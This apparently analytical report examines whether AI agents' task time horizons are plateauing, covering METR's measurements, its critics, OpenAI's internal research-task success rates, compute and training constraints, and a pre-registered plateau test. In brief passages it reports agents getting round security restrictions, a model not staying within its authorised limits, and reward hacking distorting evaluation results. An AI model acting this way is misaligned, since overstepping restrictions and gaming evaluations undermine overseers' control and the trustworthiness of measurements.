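A chart of public models can stop rising because new models are missing from it. METR publishes a horizon only after a model's release, and only if it has an estimate it considers reliable. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't have the capacity to test every important model. Its tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. METR warns readers not to treat the published results as a complete record of the most capable models.

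In 2026 the companies' decisions added to these gaps. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September after its agents got round security restrictions. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. None of these decisions implies that the companies had run out of ways to improve their models. OpenAI's public series resumed in November with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

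Shelving a release and pausing training affect the chart differently. Suppose a company's best model has a horizon of 16 hours, its horizons double every four months, and it releases nothing for eight months. If development continued as usual, the next release would have a horizon of 64 hours, on the old trend line. If the company had stopped all development for two of those months, the next release would reach only about 45 hours, and later models would improve at the old rate but stay two months behind the old trend line. A technical limit would make models fall further and further below that line, even though training and releases continued.

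Results from unreleased models, like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic, can show what happened during such a gap. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models, so it would have missed any progress in models that companies had not yet released.

Internal results are an imperfect substitute because outsiders usually cannot verify them and companies may choose which ones to disclose. They may also confirm a flat line because the company stopped development for long enough. The plateau would then be real, but it would not be evidence of a technical limit.

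### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval moves far above the estimate | Too few hard tasks | Count the sound long tasks that the model still fails, and look at the 80% horizon |
| Several models share the same maximum horizon | Lower bounds plotted as exact values | Refit the growth curve with a method for censored data |
| The trend bends when new tasks are introduced | Wrong human times or a different mix of tasks | Run the same models on both sets |
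| Scores level off below 100%, and strong models fail the same tasks | Defective tasks | Have experts attempt those tasks and inspect the scoring |
| The horizon changes greatly with the treatment of cheating | Reward hacking | Compare the results under each rule, then close the loopholes and rerun |
| Many models shift when the software or settings change | Different test conditions | Rerun older models under the new conditions |
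| No new record appears while releases or measurements are scarce | Missing models or paused training | Look for internal results, and see whether later models return to the old trend |

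## Comparing benchmark trends with success at real work

Even a test with many sound, difficult tasks covers only work that suits a test. Agents could keep improving on METR's tasks while levelling off on the rest of what programmers and researchers do. Until recently, almost nobody outside the AI companies could check this. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them, and Google has since released similar figures.

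### What the critics say

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Much of his case rests on differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and ordinary work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, it rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. Its environment changes little except through its own actions.

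METR turned these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to rate every task that takes a person at least a minute. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to real work.

He also doubts the data behind the horizons. Of the 35 task families he could identify in METR's main set of software tasks, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks, so models may have memorized some of the answers. Most of the people METR timed were professional contacts of its employees. METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly.

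Marcus objects mainly to the 50% success rate, which he considers far too low to show that a model is reliable. He adds that the chart covers only software, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't show whether a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. He compares people who extrapolate the chart with someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects it to keep doubling until college. The analogy is a good reason to expect the trend to end eventually, but it doesn't indicate when.

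Whether a 50% success rate is too low depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes a researcher two hours and an agent succeeds half the time. If checking takes 15 minutes and the researcher redoes every failed task, the average time is 15 + 60 = 75 minutes, which saves 45 minutes. If checking takes an hour, the agent saves no time at a 50% success rate but would save 36 minutes at 80%.

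Most of these objections concern the level of the growth curve rather than its slope. For instance, hourly pay would not affect the doubling time if it lengthened every human completion time by the same factor. Witkin accepts that models improve at similar rates at the 80% and 50% success thresholds, and Marcus says the two charts have the same general shape. Kwa and colleagues also found similar trends on the messier and cleaner halves of their tasks, though they only tested models up to early 2025.

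Memorized answers could make growth look faster than it was, because newer models learn from newer data and are more likely to have seen a published solution. Progress could also slow on kinds of work that METR leaves out, and reanalysing METR's data cannot show whether this is happening.

### Success on OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention.

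| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Taken at face value, these figures rule out a plateau on such tasks between March and October. Agents completed the longer tasks more often in October than they had the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

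Success varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT, 2026) reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

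Agents did worst at code for running models, which is fairly easy to test, so this pattern doesn't fit a simple division between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgment. The categories may also differ in typical task length, so some of the variation could come from longer tasks being harder.

The success rate also depends on how much human help an agent is allowed. In an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would therefore cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half.

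### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for tasks inside OpenAI and about nine minutes for tasks inside Google. For comparison, he converts ECI scores to METR horizons, counting every 5 ECI points as one doubling of the horizon. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

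Some of the gap may come from how each source defines human time. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about 3.3-fold. The conversion also adds uncertainty. A 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours at 80% success, but the longest on Naam's chart is four hours (for Claude Mythos Preview), which is 15 times OpenAI's internal figure.

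A gap between the two horizons does not by itself imply slower growth on real tasks. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, agents would reach the benchmark's current level on real tasks in about 20 months. Naam recognises that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap. More importantly, he argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Google has published figures for only one period, so its nine-minute figure cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

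### The same data at 50% and 80%

OpenAI's two length bands are enough to fit a rough success curve of the type METR uses. The fit treats every task as if its length were the geometric midpoint of its band, which is 170 minutes for the two-to-four-hour band and 339 minutes for the four-to-eight-hour band. Before rounding, these midpoints are exactly one doubling apart.

In October, the success rates of 46% and 35% correspond to log-odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.46. The 50% horizon, where the log-odds are zero, is 0.16/0.46 = 0.35 doublings below 170 minutes, or 133 minutes. The 80% horizon, where the log-odds are 1.39, is about 3.4 doublings below 170 minutes, or 16 minutes.

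In March, the log-odds were −1.21 and −1.90, a drop of 0.69 per doubling. The same steps give horizons of 51 and 13 minutes.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March | October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The 50% and 80% horizons diverged because the success curve became flatter. In March, the curve was about as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on METR's tasks, and the 50% horizon was four times as long as the 80% horizon. By October, the 50% horizon was eight times as long as the 80% horizon. METR saw a similar divergence with Claude Opus 4.5.

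OpenAI also tracks its models on an internal version of the ECI, and iXBT reports that their scores have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, it should grow 3.8-fold over seven months, doubling every 3.7 months. Progress on research tasks was somewhat slower than predicted at 50% success. At 80%, it was about five times slower, which agrees with Naam's account.

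The length of work that agents take on therefore appears to be growing rapidly, with very little growth in the length they complete successfully 80% of the time. If both the benchmark trend and the 80% trend continued for another year, Naam's 33-fold gap would grow to about 170-fold.

### Weaknesses in these estimates

The 80% horizon is much less certain than the 50% horizon. The shortest tasks in the two bands take two hours, so a horizon of 16 minutes lies far outside the data. The estimate depends almost entirely on the slope between two points, and it can rise when agents do worse. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the method would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes instead of 16, and the stall would disappear. The 50% horizon would change only from 133 to 144 minutes.

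This estimate agrees with Naam's 16 minutes partly by coincidence. He raised his figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, but the calculation above does not. If a tenth of the tasks in both bands were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would have risen from about 15 minutes to 26. That growth is still slower than the benchmark trend, but more than twice as fast as growth from 13 to 16 minutes.

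Uneven progress could also flatten the curve. Suppose that in March agents had a 50% horizon of 51 minutes on all research tasks, and that by October the horizon had grown eightfold on half of them and not at all on the other half. If the curve for each half were as steep as in March, the average success rates in October would be 47% and 34%, almost exactly what OpenAI found. The 80% horizon for all the tasks together would be 26 minutes. More importantly, the averages would hide very fast growth on some kinds of work and a plateau on others. To detect that, OpenAI would have to publish results over time for each kind of work separately, using tasks of similar length.

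The task lengths are also estimates. If some tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band actually take one hour, and some in the shorter band take ten, the success rates in the two bands will look more alike than they should. The fitted curve will then be too flat and the 80% horizon too short. These errors can therefore explain some of the gap between real work and benchmarks, but if their size stayed constant, they would not explain why the curve became flatter between March and October.

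Researchers also changed which tasks they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents' daily running time per researcher rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. If monitoring rose from 20% to 40% of tasks and the rest were code for running models, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the models. OpenAI's September report did find notable growth between January and August in monitoring and technical help, where agents now succeed most of the time.

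But that report also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. If the tasks within each band became harder, the success rates would understate progress. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

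The November report used an updated method, so its results cannot directly extend the September series, which ran from January to July. For the September series, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify outcomes and excluded those that remained uncertain. This exclusion favours tasks with a clear result, the same bias Witkin finds in METR's tasks. Real-work data like these are closer to ordinary research than a benchmark is, but they can still miss the work that is hardest to assess.

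OpenAI's data are good evidence that agents became more useful on two-to-eight-hour tasks during 2026, but these faults make them weak evidence that the 80% horizon nearly stopped growing. A comparison that included tasks of 5 to 60 minutes and used the same method every month would provide much better evidence of whether it did.

### Tests of judgment

Agents at OpenAI do little of the work that takes judgment, such as choosing a research direction or recognising a bad experiment. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment. Progress could level off first on such work, because it is harder to train for.

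Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models graded the arguments worse than people did.

These results show that ability is low, but not that it is growing slowly. A count of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs improve. Suppose the quality of a model's designs follows a bell curve, and a design is useful if it reaches a fixed threshold. If the average is three standard deviations below the threshold, about one design in 700 is useful. At two below, it is one in 44, and at one below, one in six. Three improvements of one standard deviation each would raise the share from nearly zero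 to a half, but a small sample might contain no useful designs until after the first or even the second improvement.

METR did see improvement on this task. It rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This bar must be lower than the standard of usefulness that every design failed. The change suggests that this kind of judgment has not completely stopped improving, but two grades a year apart cannot distinguish exponential growth from slowing growth. The grades also have no unit, so the size of the improvement cannot be compared with progress in coding.

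The result on philosophical arguments compares models with people at a single point in time, so it does not show a trend. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work and said a fuller understanding would take much more research.

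Repeated comparisons could show a trend even without automatic scoring. METR could ask its researchers to compare designs from older models, newer models and people without telling them who made each one. A formula like the one the ECI uses would then convert each model's share of wins into a score on a common scale. The scores would not convert naturally to hours, but if new models persistently failed to beat older ones, that would be direct evidence of a plateau in judgment.

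## Looking for causes of a slowdown in compute, data and training methods

A growth curve fitted to release dates cannot be used to predict when growth will slow, because the passing of time does not by itself improve AI models. Since 2019 developers have used more computing power (compute), more data and better training methods every year. These inputs grew fairly steadily, so the date was a good stand-in for them, but it will be a poor one if one of them slows down. For example, a curve fitted to time horizons up to today gives the same forecast whether investors stop funding new data centres next year or carry on.

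### A model based on inputs

Effective compute can replace the date in the formula for the growth curve. It is the product A · C, where C is the compute used to train a model and A measures how efficiently the training methods use it. If A doubles, developers need only half as much compute for the same result. The horizon h is then

log h = α + γ · (log A + log C),

where α sets the level and γ is the number of times the horizon doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If A and C grow exponentially, their logarithms rise in straight lines, and so does log h. If either grows more slowly, the line on METR's chart becomes less steep.

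*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that γ is about 0.454 and that A grows about 3.5-fold a year. The table adds the assumption that training compute grows fourfold a year (two doublings), and then halves that rate to one doubling a year.

| Case | Growth of compute per year | Growth of efficiency per year | Horizon doublings per year | Doubling time |
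|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.73 | 6.9 months |
| Compute slows, efficiency does not | 2-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.27 | 9.4 months |
| Both slow by half | 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 0.86 | 13.9 months |

In the steady case, compute doubles twice a year and efficiency doubles 1.81 times a year, for a total of 3.81 doublings a year. Multiplying this total by 0.454 gives 1.73 doublings of the time horizon a year, close to METR's long-run trend.

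How much a compute slowdown matters therefore depends on whether efficiency would slow down too. Researchers find better training methods partly by running experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and a positive β means that proportional gains get harder to find as methods improve. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth of all research compute then halves the growth of efficiency as well, and the horizon's log slope also falls by half.

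In the model, A has no ceiling. If research compute stopped growing, A would keep rising, but each doubling would take longer than the last. A compute limit, even a severe one, would therefore cause a lasting slowdown in the horizon's growth but would not by itself make the horizon level off.

### How long a compute slowdown could delay progress

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. Compared with a simple extrapolation, the model predicts a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period.

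The model was tested on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share the same training methods. Log horizon rose roughly linearly with log training compute but flattened at the top of the range. One slope fitted both families fairly well, with an R² of 0.91 after allowing for their different levels.

A shortage of data may explain some of this flattening. Meta trained the small and large Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the larger models had less data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, R² rose to 0.95. Some flattening remained, and including it in the forecast delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. The correction also suggests that if developers ran short of useful training data, extra compute would still help, but each doubling would add less to the horizon.

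Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits the search for better methods. This assumption rules out a runaway loop in which AI improves its own software without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change the result much more.

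The forecasts also assume that horizon growth was constant from 2019 to 2025. METR's later estimates show faster growth since 2024, although compute growth did not speed up to match. If those estimates are right, something other than total compute sped up progress, and the forecasts depend on whether the speedup will last.

### Growth of compute, spending and electricity

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the following growth rates.

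| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold |

Training compute cannot keep growing twice as fast as chip sales forever. It has done so partly because the leading companies have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world total tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world total by the end of the year. If their combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it will reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Their growth must then fall to the world's rate,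 unless chip production speeds up. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, annual spending would have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the whole economy.

Longer training runs have also added to training compute, and this source of growth may end sooner. Epoch AI found that the length of runs has grown 1.4-fold each year and that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold, though developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

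Money has not run out yet. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. But Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that only Microsoft still had a positive cash flow after this spending, and that the four companies together lost $900 billion in market value the day after announcing their results. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* gives a Bank of America estimate that spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. If that estimate covers the same four companies, it is about 60% above their plans for 2026, and they would have to borrow or sell shares to pay for part of it.

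Supply delays already limit data centre construction. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment to persist "in the coming years", according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Computertrends' *Datová centra spotřebovávají elektřinu rychleji, než ji USA dokážou vyrábět* predicts that the shortage of chips and memory will ease in late 2027 or early 2028, but that a lack of electricity could start to block new American data centres around 2030.

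This warning comes from the insurance broker Howden, which found that data centres' demand for power is growing by 19% a year and the American grid by 2%, according to Arshad's *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (2026). Companies can generate their own power instead, but the equipment is scarce too. Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026) puts the American waiting list for large gas turbines at about six years. Anthropic instead agreed to buy smaller gas generators with a combined output of up to 1.7 gigawatts, due within two years.

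The IEA's projections imply a slowdown much like the one in the worked example. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that 93 large AI sites grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, or about threefold a year. The IEA expects the world to add 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, three quarters of it for AI. Adding those 90 gigawatts to the existing 17 would be growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. OpenAI's power use tripled in a year when its compute quadrupled, so its compute per watt rose by about a third. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, growth in AI compute would fall from about fourfold a year to about twofold.

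This calculation is rough. It leaves out AI capacity at other sites, and including it would make the slowdown larger, but the leading companies could also take a bigger share. The IEA's scenario is also a projection, not a physical limit. Most of these sources expect serious constraints closer to 2030 than to 2027, so compute alone is unlikely to cause a plateau within the next year. On one reading of its internal forecast, OpenAI will have 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which would mean its power use had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025 instead of threefold. In the model, that would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about four and a half months, too small a change to see on METR's chart.

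### Was the growth since 2024 a one-time gain?

A slowdown could come sooner if the faster growth since 2024 came from a single expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a computer rewards correct answers. Reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, so developers could increase it many times at little cost.

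The low starting point matters because scaling up reinforcement learning takes much more additional compute once its share of the total is large. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. The same increase raises the total by 90% at a share of 10%, and by 450% at a share of 50%. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year while the share of reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. Once its share stops rising, it can grow only as fast as the total, fourfold a year.

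Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* adds that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. Ord compared two charts of mathematics contest scores that OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times as much inference compute (the compute a model uses while answering), the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. The second increase is roughly half as large, so matching the first would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that most future gains from this method will require models to produce much longer chains of reasoning. Users pay for this longer reasoning every time they run a model, whereas a developer pays for training once.

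In an online discussion, Ord said he expected a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He thought reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. The earlier forum post on tenfold yearly growth forecast that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2027. The gains already made would last, since two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months.

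The evidence fits the first part of this account better than the slowdown at its end. Epoch AI found that reasoning models began a faster trend, and the gains were largest on tasks that computers can check. But the public ECI frontier has kept rising at about the same rate through most of 2026, which is evidence against an early slowdown but not against one in 2027.

### Replies from efficiency, new methods and AI research

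Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning is expensive but considers Ord's figure of 10,000 very uncertain. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change those slopes. In one study of smaller models, an improved reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a common alternative did. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still cheap.

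The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has also fallen very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (short pieces of text) to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. If this continues, a task that costs $50,000 at first could cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. But the most capable model at any given time sets its record at the initial price, so falling costs raise the record only if developers use the savings to train or run better models. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the savings, because small models that imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on them.

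Estimates of training efficiency are even less certain. Whitfill and colleagues give the 3.5-fold yearly improvement a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. At the low end, compute accounts for most of the growth in horizons. At the high end, efficiency matters so much more than compute that slower compute growth would hardly affect the trend, unless it also slowed the search for better methods.

New training methods could have the same effect as reinforcement learning did, by giving developers something they can scale up at little expense. The record since 2019 shows that this can happen but not how often. Someone who expects another such method in 2027 would have a stronger case if they could name it and cite early results.

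The most specific reply is that AI assistance in research could offset slower compute growth. METR credited this assistance with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which came without faster growth in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Using the version of their model that includes human researchers, we calculate that if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, effective research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to make up for it.

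AI agents might supply that much. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. However, spending measures how much the researchers use agents, not how much useful research the agents do. The calculation also assumes that labour can always replace some compute, which people who expect a compute bottleneck dispute.

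### The log slope in 2027

The table shows growth rates for the 50% horizon in 2027 under these views. Except for the return to a seven-month doubling time, the figures are extrapolations from recent rates rather than published forecasts.

| View | Log slope per year | Doubling time | Growth during 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one-time gain from reinforcement learning ends | 1.2 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
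| Efficiency and new methods keep the recent trend going | 2.1 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| AI assistance spreads Anthropic's recent pace to the whole frontier | about 4 | about 2 months | more than 50-fold |

At 5 ECI points per doubling, these are gains of roughly 9, 15 and 29 points a year. Ord's argument and, from around 2028, the compute model both imply a lower log slope, but neither requires a complete halt. Anyone who expects a plateau in 2027 has to explain why progress from better methods and from the remaining growth in compute would stop as well.

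By the end of 2027, the slowest path would be 1.3 doublings below the middle one, which is about the error in a single model's horizon, so telling them apart would take several models or several measures that agree. The fastest path should be much easier to recognise, provided METR's tasks are long enough to measure it.

### Why a known cause makes flattening more likely to last

Horizons can appear flat for several months because of noise or a gap between releases. A real slowdown is more likely if we know of a cause. As an invented example, suppose that steady growth produces a flat half-year 20% of the time and a real slowdown produces one 80% of the time. If we see no slowdown in the inputs, we might give a real slowdown in horizons a 10% chance beforehand, and a flat half-year would raise that to 31%. If compute growth has already halved, we might start at 50%, and the same flat half-year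 would raise that to 80%.

Knowing the cause also helps estimate how long the flattening will last. A six-year queue for turbines will not clear in a few months, whereas a company that deliberately pauses training can resume it. If growth slows because reinforcement learning already uses a large share of compute, it should stay slow until developers find another method to expand.

Different causes of a slowdown should also produce different patterns. A worldwide shortage of chips or power should eventually slow most developers on most kinds of task. If reinforcement learning stops expanding, the slowdown should be clearest in mathematics and programming, where that training helped most. If the horizon flattens on one set of tasks while compute, efficiency and scores elsewhere keep rising, a fault in the test is the more likely explanation.

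The slow stretch of 2025 had no known cause in compute, data or training methods. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled that year, and no other major input is known to have slowed. The stretch ended with Claude Opus 4.5.

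## Setting a plateau test in advance and applying it

In late 2025 an analyst could have made the time horizon's growth look stalled or steady by choosing a different starting model. To avoid this temptation, medical researchers register a trial by publishing its measure and its rule for success before they see any results. Forecasters could do the same when testing for a plateau in AI. The thresholds below are one reasonable choice, not an established standard, and others would work as well if forecasters set them in advance.

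### What to fix before the data arrive

The main measure is METR's 50% horizon on its TH2 tasks, counted in doublings, with the 80% horizon reported next to it. If METR changes its tasks during the test, some models need estimates on both the old and new tasks to link the two series. The registration should name these models, since METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it moved to TH1.1, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

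The rule for choosing frontier models also matters, because a fit to only record-setting models stays just as steep during a year without records. A safer rule includes every new flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whether or not it sets a record, plus any record-setting model from another company.

The baseline slope comes from the two years before the test and then stays fixed, because repeated refitting would gradually absorb a slowdown into the baseline. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that frontier horizons double about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 0.28 doublings a month, or about tenfold growth a year. For the ECI, the baseline is Epoch AI's 14 points a year.

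| Claim | Condition on the 50% horizon | Matching rate on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Doubling time of at least 4.8 months, and a 95% interval for the slope that lies wholly below the baseline | 10.5 points a year or less |
| Passed inflection | Doubling time of at least 7.2 months, and later models that fit a logistic better than a slower exponential | 7 points a year or less |
| Plateau | Growth of at most half a doubling a year (about 40%), and a 95% interval that excludes a full doubling | 2.5 points a year or less |

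The slowdown threshold is a slope a quarter below the baseline, which would turn tenfold yearly growth into less than sixfold. The inflection threshold is twice the early doubling time, which is the doubling time of a logistic curve at its inflection. The comparison with a slower exponential is necessary because a horizon that doubles every 7.2 months still gains more hours each month than the month before.

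### How much data the test needs

The standard error of a slope is the typical size of its error. It depends on the noise in each model's horizon, σ, and on how widely the release dates tᵢ are spread around their average t̄:

standard error = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²).

For eight models released at even intervals over twelve months, the square root of the summed squared deviations of release dates from their mean is 11.1 months. If each horizon has independent noise with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the standard error of the slope is 0.5/11.1, or 0.045 doublings a month. A change in the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months lowers the slope by 0.139 doublings a month, or about three standard errors. A test with a threshold of 1.96 standard errors would detect this slowdown 87% of the time. If the noise is a full doubling, the same change is only 1.5 standard errors, and the test would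 miss it about two-thirds of the time.

The table assumes that models keep coming out at the same rate. The last two columns give the size of the drop, measured in standard errors, when growth halves.

| Window | Models | Noise of half a doubling | Noise of a full doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 18 months | 12 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 24 months | 16 | 8.2 | 4.1 |

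Both noise levels are realistic. METR's interval for GPT-5 corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which is near the limit of the TH1.1 tasks, corresponds to about 0.9 of a doubling. The table slightly overstates the chances of detection because it treats the noise level as known. If analysts estimate it from the same eight models, the usual correction for small samples raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.45 standard errors, and the chance of detecting a halving drops from 87% to about 73%.

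A complete stop is much easier to distinguish from the old trend. After twelve flat months, the frontier would be 3.3 doublings, or about tenfold, below trend, such as 40 hours when the trend predicted 400. But ruling out the trend does not establish a plateau, because growth might have continued slowly. If growth had stopped and the noise were half a doubling, the data would meet the plateau condition only 46% of the time after twelve months, but 90% after eighteen. A plateau test should therefore run for at least eighteen months.

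Adding models doesn't reduce errors that all of them share. A constant error, such as the shared error in human times that ErnestScribbler tested, hardly changes the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length changes the slope. Suppose the true record goes from 40 to 160 hours in a year, and METR's human times are correct for 40-hour tasks but half the true value for 160-hour tasks. The measured horizon would then double once instead of twice. That would lower the measured growth rate by 0.083 doublings a month, nearly twice the standard error in the example.

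### Comparing curves fairly

A logistic curve has one more parameter than an exponential, so it can fit past data better even if growth never slows. Rolling forecasts, which Epoch AI used to test for a speed-up, remove most of this advantage by scoring each curve only on models released in the six months after the fit. The errors should be measured in doublings rather than hours.

Starting from 40 hours, the baseline trend predicts 127 hours after six months, a trend half as steep predicts 71, and a plateau predicts 40. The baseline and plateau predictions are 1.7 doublings apart, so with noise of half a doubling, one model released at that point would be enough to distinguish them fairly well. It would not be enough to reliably distinguish either from the half-as-steep trend.

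*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, includes a check of this kind. It fits a straight line to the log horizons of models released before coding agents took off, then compares later models with that line. It also resamples the models 10,000 times, which captures uncertainty that METR's resampling of tasks leaves out. But it follows METR's rule of omitting models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This is a poor choice for a plateau test because it removes the strongest models and keeps weaker ones released alongside them, which can make growth appear to level off. Including the omitted models and treating their horizons as lower bounds avoids the problem.

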